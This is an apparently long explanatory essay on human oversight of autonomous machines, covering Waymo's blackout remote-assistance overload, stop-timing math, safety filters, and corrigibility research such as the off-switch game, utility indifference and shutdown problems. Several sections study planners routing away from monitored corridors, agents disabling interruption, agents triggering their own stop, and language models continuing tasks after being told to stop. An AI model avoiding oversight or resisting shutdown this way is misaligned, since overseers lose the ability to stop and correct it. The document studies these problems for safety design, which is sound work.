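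Human approval can break down when many machines ask for it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 pm, and that it suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

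The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the approval system failed only in part. Its weakness was staffing. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 per worker, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That is enough if cars need help one at a time, but in a blackout many need it at once.

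Waymo responded by making its cars ask people less often. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announces updates that give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests to people. Asking less often probably reduces traffic jams, but it also removes a human check, so responsibility for a bad crossing would rest more heavily on the software.

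### Vetoing an action in time

A veto or an emergency stop works only if detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and transmitting the command take less time than remains before a safe stop becomes impossible. For a machine moving at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, with braking deceleration $a$, the condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} < \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

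The first term on the right is the time until the machine reaches the obstacle. The second allows for the stopping distance, $v^2/2a$, which the machine would cover in $v/2a$ seconds at its original speed.

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.125 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 3 metres ahead, the robot must begin braking within 1.875 metres, or 1.25 seconds. If an overseer's stop command took 2.3 seconds to arrive, the robot would already have hit the obstacle at full speed, 2 seconds after it came into view.

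Transmission takes part of that time. Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction for its remote workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending an image to the worker and a command back therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. With the same delays, the robot's overseer would have 0.95 or 0.75 seconds left to notice the obstacle and react, and attention drifts during a long shift. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American driverless-vehicle companies in 2026 and found that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

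Slowing down near blind corners gives the overseer more time:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time left to begin braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.13 m | 1.25 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 2.5 s |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.28 m | 3.6 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m | 5.75 s |

An overseer who needs 2.3 seconds can stop the robot in time if it approaches the corner at no more than about 1.06 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, a six-metre stretch takes six seconds instead of four, so a route with 30 such stretches takes a minute longer. The hospital can weigh that minute against the risk of injury, and a court can do the same afterwards.

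The robot has less time to stop if the obstacle is a person walking towards it. If a nurse approaches at 1 metre per second without looking up, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 0.15 seconds to begin braking. At 1 metre per second it has 0.75 seconds, and at 0.5 it has about 1.6. The overseer, who needs 2.3 seconds, would be too late at all three speeds, but an automatic brake that reacts in 0.2 seconds would work at the two lower ones. A company that names a remote overseer as the main protection for people in corridors is therefore relying on someone who cannot act in time. The overseer is better suited to hazards that develop slowly, such as a robot that keeps returning to a crowded ward.

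### When the safety layer has the same blind spot

People are often too slow to intervene, so many designs add a software layer that checks each proposed action and can veto it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a design in which this layer uses the same observations as the controller it checks, so a blocked camera gives both bad data.

A safety filter can share the planner's mistake even when the camera works. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a simulation in which a planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's encoder left it out of the internal state. The researchers compared a safety filter that read the planner's internal state with one that had its own encoder, trained only to recognise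 danger. They tuned both to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

A further test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter that shared the planner's internal state could not tell the scenes apart in any pair, while the filter with its own encoder told them apart in 86% of pairs. The shared filter met the 2% target overall but accepted 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused, against 2.9% for the separate filter. A safety certificate that gave only the overall figure would have hidden this weakness.

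The shared filter also refused nearly twice as many safe actions as the separate one. The ball reached 39% of reachable goals with the shared filter, compared with 72% with either the separate filter or no filter. Using a separate filter did not reduce the share of goals reached, although this evidence comes from one maze and one world model.

A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discarded, but only if the sensors picked it up. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter that used only an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, because a camera shows temperature poorly. The filter that also had a thermal camera never failed. In a second task,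 the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only model rated a spill as unlikely in more than half of the movements that caused one, while a model with a touch sensor did so only once.

Kim and colleagues also found that training with the extra sensor made a robot safer, though more cautious, even when it had only a camera in operation. That may help an integrator who cannot afford a thermal camera on every machine. It would not protect the nurse behind the bed, whom no sensor on the robot can detect. The hospital would need a sensor elsewhere, such as on the ceiling, or a rule that slows the robot whenever its view is blocked.

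### Stopping, and what to do when nobody answers

A stop control, which some laws require, should work even when the machine has misunderstood its surroundings. A button that cuts power to the wheels and applies the brakes does. A bystander's signal, such as a police officer's raised hand, works only if the car recognises it, so it depends on the same perception that may have caused the danger. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions that people were directing by hand, according to the motoring journalist Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

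Remote staff can also give wrong instructions. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the office says a federal investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on this claim.

If nobody answers, the machine needs a fallback that it can carry out alone. Mootz and colleagues define a recoverable set, which contains every state from which a fixed backup action, such as braking, leads to a safe resting state without an accident on the way. In symbols,

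$$C = \{x : x_0, \dots, x_H \notin F,\; x_H \in T\}$$

where $x_0 = x$ is the current state, the later states follow from braking for $H$ steps, $F$ contains the failures and $T$ contains the safe resting states. If the machine only takes actions that keep it inside $C$, it can always still brake safely. It can ask the overseer a question and keep moving, then brake by itself at the last moment that leaves it in $C$. Silence from the control room would cost time but not safety.

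An early request gives the overseer a better chance of answering. In the earlier example, a robot that asked about a blocked view 10 metres ahead would have 5.9 seconds before it had to brake, instead of 1.25.

The guarantee holds only if the resting state is safe. A ball at rest in a maze stays safe, but a robot stopped in a hospital doorway may block a stretcher, and a stopped car may block an ambulance. After the San Francisco blackout, people had to move more than 60 Waymo cars, some of which were in the way of emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. Stopping may be sensible for one car but bad for a fleet, so someone has to decide which cars move first.

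The best fallback therefore depends on the place. Stanford Law School lists slowing down, stopping, asking for help and switching to a simpler controller as possible safe responses. A hospital robot that gets no answer could slow to walking pace, pull in beside a wall away from doors, and sound an alert. Staff should also be able to release its brakes and push it aside. After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that regulators should make sure companies have backup remote operators for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail.

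The wording of international regulation has moved in a similar direction. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A drafting proposal from May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase describes the vehicle's final state, and "mitigated" allows for some remaining risk.

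A company's fallback can also create work for others. When a robotaxi passenger does not wake at the end of a trip, remote staff often have to call the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of them led to a hospital trip, the Los Angeles Times reports. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in the article, argues that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when someone else handles it.

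### Reversing the result

A person can sometimes undo what the machine did. Staff can retrieve medicines delivered to the wrong ward if they notice before a patient takes them, and a software agent's owner may be able to cancel an order. Undoing an action requires a record of what changed and enough time to check it before the deadline for reversing the action. A developer can help by making the machine delay the irreversible step, for instance by keeping the medicine drawer locked until a nurse confirms the delivery.

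Machines can also repair violations themselves. Waldner and colleagues gave their planner a rule to move the cube to the nearest legal cell if it was in the forbidden one. In one experiment, they added a new rule partway through each trial that cancelled earlier permissions. In 152 of the 400 trials, the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 114 of those the robot had moved it to a legal cell by the next step.

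The repair rule also fired by mistake. In the main experiment it fired 129 times for the Legislated Planner, and in 68 of those cases the position estimate was wrong and the cube had never been in the forbidden cell. In a hospital, a robot that reverses out of a doorway because it wrongly detects that it is blocking the way could hit someone behind it. An automatic reversal needs the same checks as the original action, including one from a sensor not used for the position estimate.

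## Whether a planner has reason to accept being stopped

A planner that can predict an override may take it into account when comparing plans. If the world model predicts that an overseer will stop the robot on one route but not on another, the two routes get different scores.

Suppose the hospital robot's cost function adds one point for each second of travel and 100 points for a medicine that never arrives. The main corridor takes 60 seconds, but the overseer has a camera there and stops the robot on one trip in ten, on average halfway along. The expected cost is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (30 + 100) = 67 points. A back corridor without a camera takes 65 seconds, and nobody stops the robot there, so the expected cost is 65 points. The planner therefore picks the back corridor, without needing an instinct for self-preservation or any programming to avoid supervision.

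An agent that maximises almost any fixed goal scores higher if it keeps running, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015). If shutdown ends its reward, the agent gains by preventing shutdown whenever it expects more reward to come. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this in which an agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal, and it scores highest by taking a longer path to disable the interruption first.

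A planner has an incentive to avoid being stopped only if its world model predicts the stop, it has an action that makes the stop less likely, and its forecast reaches far enough ahead. A robot that plans five seconds at a time cannot avoid a camera half a minute away. Soares and colleagues accept that a simple machine is easy to switch off, and say the problem arises when a system is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge.

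A system's goal may also include obedience. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that one can infer little about a particular agent's behavior from a theorem about most possible goals. For a robot with a written cost function, engineers can determine whether it has reason to accept a stop by checking how the function scores one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, which has expected value $E[U]$, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a rational human allows the plan when $U$ is positive and switches the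 robot off when $U$ is negative, so waiting has expected value $E[\max(U,0)]$.

Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The averages must follow the same order:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The human's decision then gives the robot information, and free information cannot make a rational decision worse on average.

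If a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human blocks the bad cases.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human errs at rate $e$ in both directions, stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one, waiting is worth

$$0.7(1-e)(10) + 0.3\,e\,(-20) = 7 - 13e$$

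This equals 1, the value of acting at once, when $e$ is 6/13, or about 0.46. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula that allows a different error rate for good and bad plans. Applied to the same plan, it separates several kinds of overseer:

| Overseer | Good plans stopped | Bad plans allowed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
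| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| Errs one time in ten | 10% | 10% | 5.7 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Decides by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Stops everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Asking an overseer who approves everything gives the same result as acting without asking. These figures also leave out any loss from standing idle. If the hospital loses 2 points when the robot stands idle, the robot should stop asking once the error rate passes 4/13, or about 0.31.

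Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about $U$ and shrinks as the expected value of $U$ moves away from zero. A designer cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then lose the ability to choose well. In their simulations, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Where the result fails

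A robot that is certain of its goal has no incentive to let a human stop it. If it is sure that a plan is worth +10, waiting for the human's decision is worth $10(1-e)$, where $e$ is the human's error rate. This is less than 10 if the human ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

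A delivery robot that plans with a fixed cost function may be uncertain about what will happen in a corridor, but its rule for scoring the result is already settled. It could still benefit from an overseer who can see hazards that its sensors miss, if its software treated a stop as evidence of a hazard. Otherwise, the planner would score a stop only as a failed delivery.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer a person's preferences from orders. If the robot's model is correct and the person makes mistakes, the robot sometimes disobeys and so does better than one that follows every order. When the model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant factors, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did well.

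The hospital robot's model of what people want might include speed and punctuality but not patients' sleep. If a nurse then orders it to wait outside a ward at night, waiting scores badly however the robot weighs speed against punctuality, so it would treat the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until such models improve.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a sign error in a system's code can break the result. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine pursues a human's goal while still learning what that goal is. In Carey's example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus belongs, so the system values the plan at 54 when it is actually worth −50. The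 system then carries out the plan whatever the human orders.

Disaster occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the good cases can add. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system scores continuing above stopping. If the designers instead hard-wire the system to stop on command, the human can order the safe alternative and switch off any system that disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 points.

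Hard-wiring also fails if the system can reach its goal by a path on which the stop command does not work. Carey therefore argues for a small stop module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the software is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. The button that cuts power to the robot's wheels meets the first part of this requirement, but a planner may still prefer the corridor where nobody can press it.

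Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model explains the orders it received, and keeps obeying if the model does not. Carey replied that a faulty world model can defeat this check. If the model treats two different actions as the same, one of which could be shutting down, the robot will believe it predicted every order correctly and then go on performing the wrong action.

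Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's real preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. Without it, even a machine that assists a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. For example, an overseer with a poor camera view may sensibly refuse a plan that the robot's scanner shows to be safe, so the robot would score higher by not asking. Giving the overseer better information would therefore also weaken the planner's reason to avoid supervision.

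### Indifference to being stopped

Another approach keeps the planner's goal but removes the effect of a stop on its score. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines an AI system that people can destroy with explosives and asks how to make it indifferent to the detonation. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, a correction term makes stopping worth as much as carrying on. If a delivery robot expects 10 points from finishing and 2 from stopping safely, the correction adds 8 points to stopping. The robot then has no reason to give up even a fraction of a point to make a stop more or less likely.

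Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this design, one of which is that the agent has no reason to preserve its stop control. For example, if it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not make even a small effort to ensure that the machinery obeys a shutdown command.

The second fault is that the agent can gain by arranging to be stopped when it gets bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the toss. If it builds a device that presses the agent's stop button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction gives a stopped agent the score it would expect if it were not stopped, which is now 10. A delivery robot with this flaw might trigger its own emergency stop whenever a trip went badly.

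*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the related problem of what a machine learns from repeated stops. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. Carrying now earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes carried.

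Their solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so that it does not look like a feature of the environment. The robot should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already have this property. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated long-run reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ the latest reward and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The method called Q-learning updates its estimate towards

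$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ ranges over the actions possible there. The best available action sets the value, even if a person forced the robot to do something else. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that the robot actually took, so forced stops drag its estimates down. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa repairs this. They also prove that an idealised planner can have the property in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether all learning methods can, and how to handle stops that the machine knows about in advance.

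For a robot with a world model, this suggests logging an override as a braking action, so that the model learns what braking does and not that the main corridor makes robots halt. But a robot that plans as if nobody will interrupt it does not learn from a stop that its plan was bad. It will try to pass the bed at full speed again unless someone changes its cost function or its limits. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, an assumption the off-switch game was designed to avoid.

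### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues use the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems

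"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that penalizing disobedience is a poor way to make a system accept being stopped. A penalty for deception gives a capable system a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. The paper also does not find a goal that meets all its requirements. Even "shut down" is hard to define, since a machine that abruptly drops control of a building site can injure the people on it.

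*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the system five separate objectives in strict order, with deference to people first, access to the off switch second and the task last, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation even if the system learns its objectives and plans imperfectly. The guarantee does not cover an agent that an attacker may have modified arbitrarily, because no general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever break the rules. It is possible, however, to certify that the agent will follow the rules over a limited number of steps.

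### No preference about how long to run

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more.

Thornley proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it has a preference between two futures only if they last equally long. A robot would prefer six deliveries in an hour to five, but would have no preference between one hour with six deliveries and eight hours with 48. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option gained one extra delivery, while this robot would still have no preference. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

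In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins, while the trained agent often takes the short run. The loss grows without limit as more coins are placed beyond the button.

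Thorstad also doubts that we can conclude much from Thornley's theorem about agents that people have asked to stop. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about human wishes may value complying with it. This is a good reply for systems that treat requests as evidence or value complying with them, but a delivery robot with a fixed cost function does neither.

### What this means for a right to override

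In tests from 2025 and 2026, most language models usually stopped when told to, but some carried on with the task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found no model that complied in every scenario.

For the hospital, the design of the planner matters as much as the stop button. Its managers could ask the robotics company what penalty the cost function gives a stop, whether the world model predicts stops by the overseer, and whether software updates leave the stop control intact. They could also run the robots for a week with the corridor cameras on and a week with them off, and compare the routes. If the robots use unwatched corridors more often, the overseer has little authority in practice. A legal right to override a machine is useful only to the extent that the machine's design allows it, though whether such a design is legally defective is a question for product liability.

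## How well human overrides work in practice

Even if the hospital robot always obeys a stop command, someone has to send one. The overseer in the control room must stay attentive through a long shift, notice a bad plan and act before the robot reaches the nurse. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, first radar operators and later pilots and drivers. They have found that people often miss a machine's errors, and that they also overrule machines that are right.

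### Attention over a long shift

In 1943 the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth found that people detect fewer targets after about half an hour of watching, a decline now known as the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. So a hospital policy that only tells overseers to stay alert would probably achieve little.

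Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. People may become worse at telling a target from the background, or more reluctant to report one, and early experiments supported both explanations. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the possibility that people stop looking for a while. The hospital could help a reluctant overseer by promising that nobody will be blamed for a needless stop, but that would not help one who is looking away. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and cite two studies in which motivation and interest reduced it.

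A newer experiment used a task more like the control room's. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes followed a rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. When the volunteers answered, they were right about 90% of the time, with no clear decline over the session, but they gave no answer in about 10% of trials. They also reacted roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest.

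The sample was small and young, and a break halfway through may have restored attention. Still, the result suggests that overseers who rarely have to act will react more slowly when they need to, even early in a shift. The researchers also tried to predict slow reactions from eye movements, but their best accuracy was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. An eye tracker therefore could not yet reliably warn the hospital that an overseer had stopped paying attention.

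### How long a takeover takes

Some cars drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes, counting from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis in the review, of 520 cases from the literature, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

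Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety design because some drivers take far longer than most. Drivers also need time to steer or brake safely once they have the controls. Among studies that recommended a total warning time, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further margin of 6 seconds. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds of warning, and some researchers doubt that this is enough. Warnings that come very early are also a problem, because drivers may treat them as false alarms.

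In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars tested in situations that made them leave their lane asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving it. In the driving-simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most people responded early to hazards when driving themselves, but tended to wait and react when supervising hands-off automation.

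The 2.3 seconds allowed earlier for the hospital overseer to stop a robot now looks optimistic. Drivers in the 520 cases took longer on average, even though they were sitting at the controls and were asked to act. The robot that hit the nurse predicted a clear path, so nothing in its prediction would have triggered a request for help.

### Accepting a machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed the robot instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, even though it had malfunctioned earlier.

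The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Requiring a password and a written reason to use a stop button would likewise discourage overseers from using it, because it adds work.

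Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias among trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When specialists worked on tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

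*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile under time pressure. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the researchers estimated that members of the public followed wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

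Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while this made almost no difference to the public. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and answered in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar than in 2022, when the public answered.

### Overriding a machine that was right

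In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

It is harder to say how often people wrongly override correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of all AI-advice trials. But only about half of those trials contained correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected it more than 80% of the time. The figure probably includes many people who were already right and had nothing to change. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a cleaner way to measure automation bias, by counting the cases where a person replaces a correct first judgement with a wrong machine output. A study of wrong overrides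 could count the cases where a person replaces a correct machine output with a wrong judgement.

People's willingness to overrule a machine also changes with experience. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, according to a 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In an online experiment by Violette, Wu and colleagues (*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successful runs restored their confidence after a failure. An overseer who watches the hospital robot make a few smooth trips may therefore trust it again even though nobody has fixed the fault.

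Whether an overseer reduces the total number of errors depends on both kinds of mistake. Let $p$ be the share of the machine's plans that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong plans that the overseer catches, and $w$ the share of good plans that the overseer wrongly overrides. If every catch prevents an error and every wrong override causes one, the final error rate is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)\,w$$

The overseer helps only if $pc > (1-p)w$. Suppose the overseer catches half of the bad plans and wrongly overrides 1% of the good ones. For every 1,000 plans, the results are:

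| Bad plans from the machine | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

The same overseer removes almost a third of a poor machine's errors but increases a very good machine's errors tenfold. As the robots improve, the hospital would need either an overseer who intervenes needlessly less often or limits on what the overseer can do.

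Counting all errors equally understates the value of a simple stop. In the last row, the overseer prevents one collision for every 20 needless stops. The stops are worthwhile if a collision is more than 20 times as bad as a short delay, as one that breaks a wrist surely is. Replacing the robot's plan, for instance by steering it remotely into another corridor, is riskier because a mistaken override may itself cause a collision. This is a reason to make stopping easy and remote driving harder.

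### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many policies let public bodies use algorithms only if a person reviews the results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people cannot do the reviewing these policies expect, so the policies legitimise flawed tools without correcting them. He argued that this gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), summarising his argument, calls such oversight a rubber stamp. Green would instead require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

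The table shows how an oversight rule could do harm even when the overseer catches errors. A machine that makes 50 bad plans per 1,000 still leaves 34.5 errors after human review, while a machine that makes 20 leaves 20 with no overseer. Patients and staff are less safe if the promise of human review persuades a hospital to accept the worse machine, but the overseer makes them safer if the hospital would have bought that machine anyway.

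Green wrote about government decisions, where a reviewer may never learn the right answer. An overseer can more easily judge a robot heading for a bed, but has much less time to do so, and the robot's sensors could not detect the nurse behind the bed.

### When oversight can work

Defenders of oversight reply that it fails under conditions that organisations can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of 20 researchers after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so assigning a person to the task is not enough. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the machine fails. At the next, the person detects errors and decides whether to override. At the highest, the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

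For an override to work, the right information must reach the overseer in time, and the overseer must be able to pick it out and interpret it. The overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be possible in the circumstances. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes two of these conditions more specific by recommending that training include cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and that overriding it not harm an overseer's career when managers measure throughput. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar list that adds self-control and suitable intentions. A tired overseer may lack self-control, and a bonus tied to deliveries may distort an overseer's intentions.

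| Condition | What it would mean in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Information | A ceiling camera that shows what the robot cannot see |
| Time | Alerts early enough for a slow responder, and lower speeds where no alert is possible |
| Training | Regular practice with staged failures, some of them without an alarm |
| Authority | Permission to stop any robot, with no penalty for a late delivery |
| Manageable load | Few enough robots that urgent alerts seldom coincide |

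Gaube and colleagues concede much of Green's case, including that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, that people lose the expertise they need when machines do the work, and that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting agents. For such systems they point to limits set before deployment, an idea Baum and colleagues have since developed. Baum and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is useful for planning but does not show that the template reduces harm.

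Evidence for particular designs is stronger. In a 2021 experiment cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. They also liked and trusted this design less. A hospital could ask the overseer to mark where a robot should slow down before they see its plan. This would suit approving a new route, but there would be no time for it when a robot is about to hit someone.

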